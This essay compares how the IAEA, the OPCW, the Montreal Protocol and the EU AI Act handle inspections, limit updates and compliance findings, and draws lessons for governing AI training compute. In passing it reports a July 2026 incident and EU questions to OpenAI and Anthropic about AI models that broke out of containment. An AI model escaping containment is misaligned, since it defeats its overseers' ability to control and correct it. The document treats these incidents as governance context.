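North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992, and in May it declared its nuclear material to the IAEA. By July, inspectors had found discrepancies in the declaration. North Korea had shown them less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) reports that the IAEA's samples pointed to several such operations. North Korea had therefore probably made more plutonium than it had admitted. American satellite images showed two undeclared structures that looked like stores for nuclear waste, and the waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made.

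IAEA officials briefly visited one of the sites in September, but saw only the visible part of a building under military control. Later information indicated that the building had an underground level. The staff spent the next months asking to return, in letters, at a meeting in Vienna and during a visit to North Korea in January. North Korea refused, partly because the sites were military and partly because the IAEA had used another country's intelligence.

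Hans Blix, the Director General, then invoked the special inspection procedure. The dates come from the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), except those for the Security Council, which come from Fischer.

| Date in 1993 | Event | Days since the request |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Blix requests access to the two sites and more information | 0 |
| 22 February | Blix reports to the Board | 13 |
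| 25 February | The Board decides that access is essential and urgent | 16 |
| 12 March | North Korea announces its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 31 |
| 18 March | The Board repeats its demand | 37 |
| 1 April | The Board finds North Korea in non-compliance | 51 |
| 11 May | The Security Council calls on North Korea to comply | 91 |

The Board took three days to act on Blix's first report, two on his second and one on his third. That makes about six of the 51 days between his request and the non-compliance finding. Most of the rest was time in which the IAEA was waiting for North Korea to cooperate. The Board itself allowed part of this delay, because its February resolution asked Blix to report back within a month. (Fischer gives three months, but the IAEA's own report from 1993 gives one.)

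By far the longest delay was the seven months between the first inconsistencies and Blix's formal request, before the Board had anything to decide. The staff needed time to check their measurements and give North Korea a chance to explain. The governments then took only days, which is evidence against the view that political councils are to blame for slow inspections.

A faster vote would not have got inspectors into the buildings. On 10 March North Korea put off a decision on receiving them, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and two days later it announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it was due to take effect. In May 1994 North Korea removed fuel from its reactor in a way that made it nearly impossible to work out how much plutonium the reactor had produced. That October a deal with the United States froze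 the nuclear programme but postponed the inspection of the two sites for at least five years. The deal later collapsed, and the IAEA never inspected the sites.

Under the chemical rule, Blix's team could have reached North Korea within a day or two of his request, and North Korea would almost certainly have turned it away. Governments would then have known of the refusal in the second week of February, instead of learning of it gradually over a month. A quick default can reveal a refusal sooner and so leave more time to respond, but it can't make a state admit inspectors. The one earlier special inspection, in Romania in 1992, went smoothly because the new Romanian government had asked for it.

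North Korea was also easy to vote against. It had few friends on the Board, the satellite images were persuasive, and the failure in Iraq had embarrassed everyone involved. The Board adopted the April finding by 28 votes to 2, with four abstentions. China voted against it but had no veto on the Board. It did have one in the Security Council, where it abstained on a resolution that contained no sanctions. The Board's speed in 1993 is good evidence that a council can act within days against an isolated state, but much weaker evidence of how a council would treat a request to inspect an American or Chinese AI laboratory.

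### What would show whether a council is fast enough for AI

The training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP in the earlier example would take about 15 days on 1,000 H100 chips. If another government requested an inspection on the first day, inspectors could be inside the data centre by about day 5 under the chemical timetable, and in the country by day 6 under the test-ban timetable. At the IAEA's pace in 1993, the Board would support the request on day 16, just after the run had finished. None of these procedures could contain an incident like the July 2026 escape in time.

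How quickly an inspection must start depends on how long the evidence lasts, and nobody seems to have measured this well for AI. An operator can delete records in minutes but would struggle to move thousands of chips overnight unnoticed. Researchers could test this by having one team carry out and hide a forbidden training run, and another start looking for it 12 hours, four days or 16 days later. If inspectors succeeded about as often after four days as after 12 hours, governments could keep a green-light rule without missing many more violations. If most of the evidence disappeared within a day, even the chemical weapons timetable would be too slow, and the body would need permanent monitors in the data centre.

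Governments could also rehearse the vote. The organisation preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty has practised inspections in Kazakhstan and Jordan, but the treaty's Executive Council does not exist yet, so nobody has tested whether 51 governments could decide in 96 hours. An AI council could hold unannounced drills in which its actual ambassadors had to get instructions from home. It would need many drills, because even if it met its deadline in all of the first 20, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. Drills also would not show whether a small country would vote to inspect a laboratory in a country that buys most of its exports.

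## Who may change the technical limits

A more efficient training method can make a limit nearly worthless within weeks, but inspectors can enforce only the current limit. Treaties therefore need a way to update such details without asking every member to ratify a new text. Negotiators usually label these details "technical" and create a quicker procedure for changing them. The chemical weapons treaty, the ozone treaty and the European Union's AI Act all have such a procedure, and in each case governments kept a way to block changes.

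### The chemical weapons procedure

Ordinary amendments to the Chemical Weapons Convention are hard to pass. A third of the members must ask for a special conference, a majority of all members must vote in favour with none against, and every government that voted in favour must then ratify. *Article XV* lets states use a simpler procedure when they change an annex on a purely administrative or technical matter. Changes to the Annex on Chemicals always follow this simpler procedure. The annex contains three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with little or no use except in weapons.

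The simpler procedure has five steps:

- A member state sends its proposal to the Director-General, who passes it to all the others.
- By day 60, the Director-General evaluates the consequences.
- By day 90, the Executive Council recommends that members adopt or reject the proposal.
- Members then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands.
- The Director-General notifies members of the approval, and the change takes effect 180 days later.

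The process takes about 360 days if the council uses all its time and nobody objects. Faster work by the evaluators and the council could shorten it by at most 90 days, because the other 270 are waiting periods. The council can recommend a shorter final wait, but it cannot shorten the 90 days for objections, so even an urgent change takes at least three months. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues cited, a new compute threshold would be out of date by a factor of three when it took effect.

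A single objection sends the proposal to the next yearly session of the conference of the parties. If the conference cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of the members voting can approve the proposal. One government can therefore delay a change for a long time but cannot veto it. Delays could be common in a large organisation. If each of 193 members had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection would be 86 per cent.

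The staff evaluate proposals but cannot make them. Negotiators also excluded the rules on challenge inspections from the simpler procedure. Many of those rules are technical in the ordinary sense, such as those on how inspectors secure a site, but governments evidently cared too much about them to let anyone change them that way.

### How Novichoks joined the list

Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s, when negotiators were drawing up the schedules, but did not try to add them. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), these governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new kind of weapon. The schedules were therefore incomplete from the start, and the OPCW's own scientists could do little about it. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex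 on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that the scientists looked into Novichoks in 2011 but found no information they could verify.

In March 2018 a Novichok poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. In April, Guatemala asked whether the incident might lead to a change in the list, and Russia suggested that the Director-General draft the change. But only a member state can start the procedure, and no state made a formal proposal until October. By then Dawn Sturgess, of nearby Amesbury, had died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison.

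Most of the dates below come from the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023). Kelle supplies the date of Russia's objection, and a notice by the OPCW (2019) supplies the last two. (Kelle gives 20 June for the entry into force, but the OPCW's notice gives 7 June.)

| Date | Event | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
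| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of Novichoks | 0 |
| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General evaluates the proposal | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends adoption | 90 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 175 |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts this proposal and a Russian one | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies members | 420 |
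| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect | 600 |

The staff and the council both finished on time, with a combined one day to spare. If nobody had objected, the new entries could have taken effect in October 2019. Russia's objection delayed them by eight months.

At the January meeting, Russia dissociated itself from the consensus on the joint proposal without breaking it, as Canada's ambassador put it in The Moscow Times' *Chemical Weapons Agency Agrees to Ban Soviet-era Nerve Agents*. Russia had submitted its own five-part package in November 2018. Two parts overlapped with the joint proposal, and another added one more Novichok. The fourth covered carbamates, an unrelated kind of nerve agent that the United States had studied as a weapon during the Cold War. The last covered a group of chemicals that some publications had described as Novichoks.

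The secretariat concluded that this last group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and largely for that reason the council voted down Russia's whole proposal in February 2019. Russia objected to the joint proposal, and on the same day Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's, so both went to the conference. Russia offered to merge them, but the three sponsors of the joint proposal refused. In September Russia dropped the disputed group, and in November the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus.

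Politics influenced almost every stage, but it did not simply spoil a technical process. Russia may have wanted chemicals from American research listed alongside those from Soviet research, yet Costanzi and Koblentz welcomed the addition of the carbamates because these chemicals are extremely toxic. The negotiated list was broader than the one the council had recommended in January, and the staff's assessment prevailed on the most disputed item. Because the Convention has written guidelines on what belongs in Schedule 1, the staff could compare a chemical with them, and Russia could give way without admitting anything about Salisbury. No treaty contains comparable criteria for identifying a dangerous AI training run.

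The final 180 days also had a drawback, because members did not have to declare a facility that they had dismantled before the change took effect. Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the first Novichoks were made. Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out that if Russia did so by June 2020, it would not have to declare the site under the new entries. An AI laboratory with six months' notice of a lower compute threshold could gain even more from the delay. With 1,000 H100 chips, it could complete a dozen training runs of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, one after another, before they became illegal.

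### What the list leaves to a general ban

The slow update did less harm than one might expect from the dates, because the Convention bans using any chemical to hurt or kill people through its toxicity, whether or not the schedules list it. This rule is known as the general-purpose criterion, and it made the 2018 Salisbury attack illegal even though the poison was not on any schedule. The schedules determine only what members must declare and what inspectors routinely check.

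Poisoners can change chemicals faster than governments can change lists. In August 2020, two months after the update, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from another nerve agent. Kelle notes that the agent combined structural features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself listed. Navalny died in prison in 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden concluded that he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin found in some frogs, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* reports that Russia called the accusation absurd and argued that epibatidine falls outside the Convention. That argument is much weaker because the Convention does not rely only on its lists.

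A treaty that relied only on a compute threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would be in that weaker position. A training run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP would be legal however dangerous the resulting model. Negotiators could add a general ban on building AI with certain abilities, regardless of how much compute was used. But an AI inspectorate would then have to judge a model's abilities before it exists, or at least before anyone has used it, whereas investigators can usually tell that a substance was a weapon once it has poisoned someone.

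### Adjusting the ozone limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, distinguishes adjustments from amendments. An adjustment changes the limit for a chemical that the treaty already covers. It binds every party, including those that voted against it, without new ratification. An amendment adds a new kind of chemical and binds only the states that ratify it.

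Governments must circulate a proposed adjustment six months before they meet. They first seek consensus. If that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting, which must include majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. The new limit normally takes effect six months after the official notice. The process therefore takes about a year, about as long as the chemical procedure, but no single government can delay it by objecting.

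Governments have used this power for large changes. The original treaty would have halved the consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties decided to end it by 2000, and two years later they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. Panels of scientists, engineers and industry specialists told them how fast the ozone layer was thinning and which substitutes were ready, and the governments then voted. Even with expert advice, the parties could not agree in 2003 on how much methyl bromide, a pesticide, American farmers and others could go on using, and they had to hold an extra meeting the following spring.

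For AI, lowering a threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP would be an adjustment, while a first limit on the computing power used to run finished models would be an amendment. The distinction is sensible because governments that have accepted one kind of limit have not necessarily accepted another. But the parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten their limits quickly partly because chemical companies had found substitutes to sell. The obvious substitute for computing power is a more efficient algorithm, which makes a compute threshold out of date by letting developers build equally capable models with less computing power.

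### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act already sets a legal compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer may still build and sell the model, but has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

The European Commission can change the number by delegated act. The version of the Act on ai-act-law.eu requires it to do so when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, blocks it within three months, which either can extend by another three. Blocking is difficult because it takes a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of the governments. Either institution can also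 revoke the Commission's power to make these changes.

A scientific panel advises the Commission and can send it a qualified alert. This is a formal warning that a model may pose a concrete risk across the EU, or that it should face the stricter rules despite falling below the threshold. The panel cannot classify the model itself, but the Commission can then apply those rules whatever the model's training compute. Like the general-purpose criterion, this power lets officials deal with a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

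These powers were slow to come into use. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, in April, experts and member governments were urging an update and tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Commission had not committed to a change. The panel's members took office only in June, almost two years after the Act entered into force. Since October they have helped write the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke out of containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November) lists cyber risk, loss of control and several other subjects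 for the panel's first work, but mentions neither a qualified alert nor a new threshold.

Meanwhile, politicians were changing the Act itself. The Commission proposed a set of simplifications in November 2025. Seven months later, on 16 June 2026, the Parliament adopted its position in wording that the member governments were ready to accept (Council of the EU, 2026). A delegated act could have been quicker, so the procedure probably didn't delay a change to the threshold. A likelier reason is disagreement about the threshold's purpose.

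### Measuring compute and choosing a number

Counting FLOP is mostly a technical job. Training a typical language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. Engineers from rival countries should reach much the same figure if they can see the developer's records.

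Even so, somebody has to decide what to count. Suppose the developer used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to have another model write part of the training text. If that compute counts, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the extra duties apply. Experts can settle such questions if they do it in advance and apply the answer to everyone, but it is much harder once they know which companies would fall on each side of the threshold.

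Choosing the number is different, because the same measurements can support opposite changes. Suppose the EU set its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to catch models above a certain level of ability. If the compute needed for that level falls tenfold in two years, the threshold should drop to 10²⁴. Suppose instead that the threshold was meant to single out the few largest models, so that smaller companies avoid the paperwork. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, the threshold should rise to 1.6 × 10²⁶ over the same two years. The second threshold is 160 times the first, even if everyone agrees on the measurements. The requirement that the threshold "reflect the state of the art" could justify either change.

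Under a ban, setting the limit also means deciding how many useful models to give up to prevent a dangerous one. Defenders of political councils want governments to make this kind of value judgement.

### Setting the risk and deriving the limit

The usual remedy, proposed by defenders of technical staff, is for politicians to set the acceptable risk and experts to derive the limit from it. Dutch flood defence works roughly like this. After a storm in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people, the government required dikes along the most populous part of the coast to withstand any sea level likely to occur more often than once in 10,000 years. Engineers used tide records to calculate that level, which came to about five metres above normal at the Hook of Holland. They had to extrapolate far beyond those records, but they had data to start from and understood how higher dikes reduce flooding.

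Nobody has a comparable record of disasters at different amounts of training compute. Suppose ministers decide that a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year is acceptable, and ask five experts for the highest limit that would meet this standard. The experts answer 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The most cautious answer is 10²², the median is 10²⁴, and the mean is about 2.2 × 10²⁵. The limit could vary by a factor of more than 2,000 depending on the method used to combine the answers. No statistical rule determines which method is right, so the experts would again be deciding how cautious to be. Governments would soon notice this and bargain over who sits on the panel.

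The risk also depends on much besides the limit. The same model is more dangerous if anyone can download its weights than if its developer runs it behind good safeguards, and it may be more capable if users let it run for longer. An expert who converts a level of risk into a FLOP limit has to make assumptions about access, safeguards and running time. If the safeguards later turn out to be weak, the limit will be wrong even if the expert understood training perfectly.

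Ministers may not want to name an acceptable risk, because a minister who publicly accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe will have to defend that figure after any accident. It is safer for them to ask for a limit that keeps the risk "low" and let the experts decide what "low" means. The experts then make the political decision about how much risk to accept, even though nobody chose to delegate it to them.

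Governments could avoid most of this by choosing a starting limit themselves, accepting that it is partly a guess, and asking experts only to keep it equivalent as training becomes more efficient. The experts would then have to estimate the efficiency gain, k, but not the chance of a catastrophe. If the starting limit were 10²⁴ FLOP and the experts' estimates of k ranged from 2 to 5, the new limit would lie between 2 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That range is still wide, but it is far narrower than the ten-thousandfold range in the example above, and experiments could narrow it further.

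This still requires some judgement, because a new method might make training ten times more efficient for writing software but only twice as efficient for biology. Governments would therefore have to tell the experts in advance which abilities matter most. They could also cap how far the experts may move the limit without a vote, for example by letting them cut it by at most half in any six months. That is somewhat more than the usual trend of 44 per cent. A tenfold jump in efficiency would still have to go to the council, and a power like the 30-day one in the MIRI drafts would apply in the meantime.

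## Who may declare that a state broke the rules

No matter how a treaty sets its limits, someone has to declare that a state has exceeded them, and that declaration is an accusation as well as a measurement. The IAEA leaves the accusation to its Board. The OPCW also kept its staff from assigning blame until 2018, when its members voted to let them identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria.

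### How the IAEA reaches a finding

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors determine whether a state is complying and report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and must report it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Article VI.E lets the Board make this finding by a majority of those voting. If the state does not comply, the Board can withdraw the Agency's technical help. The IAEA's General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote under Article XIX.B. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions. Article III.B.4 requires the Agency to notify the Council of questions within its competence, even if the Board has not found non-compliance.

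The safeguards agreements with individual states are looser. Under paragraph 19 of the model agreement, the Board "may" report a state if the Agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. According to John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, the negotiators wanted the Board to be able to act without definitive proof because inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished bomb (Carlson 2022, *IAEA safeguards*). A state therefore cannot escape a report just by keeping inspectors out. Carlson adds that the Board cannot treat every unexplained use of material as a diversion to weapons. The evidence has to make diversion more likely than not, and the state must have a chance to explain.

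Neither the Statute nor the agreements define non-compliance. Carlson counts six cases up to 2022, while Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, counts eight because he includes South Korea and Egypt, which the Board never reported to the Security Council. South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, and in 2004 the Board expressed serious concern but did not find the country non-compliant. The amount was far too small for a bomb and South Korea cooperated, so the decision was probably reasonable. But South Korea is an American ally, and without a written definition the Board could not show that it would have treated an opponent of the United States the same way.

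### Iran from 2003 to 2006

In June 2003 IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei reported that Iran had failed to report nuclear material and declare facilities as required, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Failed to Comply With Nuclear NPT, IAEA Reports*. The American government pressed his staff to call this "non-compliance", because the agency's Statute would then seem to require a referral to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and did not want a finding yet. Findlay reports that the IAEA's lawyers told ElBaradei he could choose whether and when to use the word, and that "breach" meant the same thing.

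ElBaradei chose the word "breaches" in his report of 10 November 2003. He had found a "pattern of concealment" but no evidence of a weapons programme, as the Carnegie Endowment (2003) noted. The Board deplored the breaches that month and warned that it would respond immediately to further serious failures, according to UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog deplores Iran’s breaches, warns of action on future violations* (2003).

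The Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until 24 September 2005, and it based the finding on failures described almost two years earlier in that same November 2003 report. It acted only after Iran restarted uranium conversion in August 2005, ending a suspension it had agreed with the three European governments. Kerr's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures* points out that even then the Board did not specify when it would refer the case. It referred the case in February 2006. By 2013 the Security Council had adopted six resolutions on Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2013).

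The delay had some benefits. From late 2003 Iran allowed inspectors wider access than its safeguards agreement required, and it ended this after the referral. If staff had been obliged to declare non-compliance in 2003, inspectors might have lost two years of that access. But Iran's chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, later said that Iran had installed equipment at its conversion plant in Isfahan during the talks.

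### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The IAEA Board acted much faster in June 2025, although it then waited over a year to refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards, September 24, 2005* (2005) reports the September 2005 vote, MyJoyOnline reports the June 2025 vote, and *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) reports the September 2026 vote.

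| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Director General's report | 10 November 2003 | 31 May 2025 |
| Board finds non-compliance | 24 September 2005, 684 days later | 12 June 2025, 12 days later |
| Vote on the finding | 22 to 1, 12 abstentions | 19 to 3, 11 abstentions |
| Board refers Iran to the Security Council | 4 February 2006, 817 days after the report | 9 September 2026, 466 days after the report |
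| Vote on the referral | 27 to 3, 5 abstentions | 23 to 3, 8 abstentions |

The 12 days are a little misleading, because inspectors had been asking Iran about traces of uranium at undeclared sites since 2019. In the May 2025 report, Director General Rafael Grossi concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, and that these had been part of a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The Board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), treated Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019 as the breach. It also found, in the wording of paragraph 19, that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted nothing to weapons. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. DW reported that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site.

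Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran's parliament then voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. The law took effect on 2 July, and the inspectors left. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. Iran cancelled it after the Board passed another resolution critical of Iran in November, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025).

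The finding should have led the Board to report Iran to the Security Council, but the Board repeatedly postponed the report. A joint statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany, published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), lists postponements in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. The four governments called the report a "mandatory obligation", though the June 2025 resolution they had sponsored left its timing open. They said the Board wanted to give Iran time to change course. This seemed to be working in June 2026, when a memorandum on ending a second war, which had begun in February, was followed by news that inspections were about to resume, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But Iran gave inspectors no access over the following months, and in September the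 Board referred Iran to the Security Council.

The Security Council discussed the referral on 27 October, and Grossi asked Iran for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Russia and China can veto any new sanctions, so the referral had little practical effect. In November the inspectors had still visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Iran's last known stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was 440.9 kilograms, which inspectors should normally check every month. They had not checked it since June 2025, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). They also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they had planned to visit on the day the bombing started.

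### The charges against Grossi

A few days into the 2025 war, Grossi told CNN that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. Esmaeil Baghaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, replied that Grossi had obscured this in a biased report. He said Western governments had used the report to get the finding against Iran, which Israel had then used as a pretext for war. Kayhan, a hard-line newspaper, called for Grossi's execution as an Israeli spy. Other Iranian officials complained that he had not condemned the attacks.

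The charge that Grossi hid the truth is weak, because he stated in his May report that the IAEA had no credible signs that the secret programme was continuing. The complaint that governments used the report for their own ends is harder to dismiss, since the Board had ordered the report in November 2024 and the four Western governments had a resolution ready within days. But the vote probably didn't cause the war. An air campaign on that scale takes months to prepare, and the 60 days President Trump had allowed for nuclear talks had just run out.

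Grossi's staff left it to the Board to call Iran's conduct "non-compliance", but Iran criticized them anyway. Keeping the verdict away from staff may therefore give them little protection from an angry government. In September 2026 Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, called the referral a political tool that had ruined confidence in the Agency's independence and impartiality, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Press TV's *Iran’s Vienna mission slams Grossi’s ‘selective outrage’ over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026) reports that in November the mission accused Grossi of a double standard on attacks against nuclear sites. Grossi's candidacy for UN Secretary-General also exposed him to criticism. Argentina nominated him in November 2025, and to win he must avoid a veto from any permanent member of the Security Council, including the United States.

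Iran has a better argument about access. In Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Najafi argued that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, because the attacks had come first. This does not affect the original finding, which concerned conduct before the war. But the Board's concerns in September 2026 also included the lack of access to the bombed sites, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the four Western governments told the Board in November that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Even if they are right, inspectors cannot determine whether the threat of another attack excuses a refusal, because that is a political judgement, and one of the governments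 making it took part in the bombing.

### How the OPCW's staff came to name attackers

In April 2014 the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission to investigate reports of chemical attacks in Syria's civil war. The mission was allowed to determine whether a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it. Its investigators interviewed 37 witnesses to chlorine attacks on three villages that spring, and reported that the bombs had come from helicopters. Only the government's side had helicopters, so any reader could conclude that it was responsible, although the investigators could not say so.

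The Security Council, including Russia, agreed in August 2015 to create a joint UN-OPCW mechanism to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The mechanism blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard agent. On 24 October 2017, Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate. Two days later, the mechanism concluded that the government had released sarin, a nerve agent, at Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia vetoed two more extensions in November, and the mechanism closed.

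Britain and other states then turned to the OPCW's own conference, where no state has a veto. At a special session on 27 June 2018, the conference voted 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The secretariat could also help any other member identify who had carried out a chemical attack on its territory, if that member asked.

Russia objected that the Convention gave the secretariat no power to assign blame, that adding this power required an amendment, and that the decision intruded on the powers of the Security Council. If an amendment had been required, the proposal would have failed, because a single vote against defeats an amendment and there were 24. As an ordinary decision, it needed two-thirds of those voting, or 71 of 106, and received 82. Returning the matter to the Security Council would have given Russia a veto again.

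Supporters replied that Article VIII of the Convention makes the conference responsible for overseeing compliance and lets it take measures to ensure that states comply. They argued that naming an attacker was a finding of fact, which imposed no penalty and did not affect the Security Council's powers. The Convention's verification annex helps their case because it already requires inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report any information that might identify the weapon's origin.

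Overall, the supporters had the stronger legal case. Still, the annex calls for information about a weapon's origin, and declaring who used it goes further. The vote was also less decisive than it looks, because 87 of the OPCW's 193 members voted neither for nor against. That November, however, members voted 99 to 27 for a budget that funded the new work.

### What the investigators found

The secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which named a perpetrator when it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that it had found the right one. This is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Its first four reports covered these attacks:

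| Report | Attack | Perpetrator named | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, March 2017, sarin twice and chlorine once | Syrian air force | 3 years |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018, chlorine | Syrian air force | 3 years 2 months |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018, chlorine | Syrian air force | 4 years 9 months |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015, mustard agent | Islamic State | 8 years 5 months |

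Much of the delay was political. The team could not exist before the 2018 vote, and the Marea investigation took only about 13 months once it began. The Syrian government refused to let the team in, so its members had to rely on earlier samples, satellite images, computer models and witnesses outside the country. Russia called this evidence unreliable. The objection has some force, but the Syrian government is in a poor position to make it because it kept the team out. The Marea report also counts against the charge that the team existed only to blame Syria's government.

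Governments kept control of the consequences. In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used at Ltamenah and the places where it had made and stored them. Syria did not, and on 21 April 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights to vote, to stand for the council and to hold office in the organisation. No member had lost such rights before. The penalty came just over a year after the first report and four years after the attacks. It was mild, because Syria's single vote had seldom mattered in an organisation of 193 states.

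### The dispute over Douma

The attack on Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, took place on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later, before OPCW investigators had seen the town. In March 2019 the fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. The mission still had no power to assign blame, but the two gas cylinders that investigators had found in damaged buildings made the question hard to avoid. The government had dropped the cylinders if they fell from the air, but the rebels might have staged the attack if somebody had placed them by hand.

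In May 2019 a group of British academics published a leaked assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, who thought it more likely that people had placed the cylinders by hand. Another inspector had complained in 2018 that edits to a draft report misrepresented the evidence. Russia and Syria cited both men as proof that the secretariat had distorted its findings to suit Western governments. José Bustani, whom members had dismissed as Director-General in 2002, also sided with the inspectors.

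An internal inquiry concluded in February 2020 that the two inspectors had breached confidentiality. Fernando Arias, the Director-General, added that they had not seen all the evidence and would not accept that it contradicted them. This was a reasonable answer to the leak but not to the engineering argument, which the identification team addressed much more fully in January 2023. The team considered whether somebody had staged the scene, compared the damage with computer models of falling cylinders, and concluded that at least one air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. It attributed 43 deaths to the chlorine. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, medical workers from Douma told AFP that his government had pressured them to deny the attack.

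The evidence for an air attack is now much stronger than the evidence for a staged one. But the secretariat let Henderson's leaked assessment circulate for nearly four years before explaining in detail why the staged-attack explanation was wrong. It could have published the assessment in 2019 with its reasons for rejecting it. Some governments would still have used the disagreement, but they could not have presented it as a secret.

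### Comparing the two systems

Neither system is reliably faster. The IAEA's Board took 12 days to reach a finding after one report on Iran and 684 days after another. In 1993, it took 51 days after the Director General requested access to North Korean sites. The Board acted quickly when most of its members wanted a finding and slowly when influential members were negotiating. The joint UN–OPCW mechanism took less than seven months to identify who was responsible for the Khan Shaykhun attack. The OPCW's own team took years, but mostly because governments had not yet authorised it or would not let it in.

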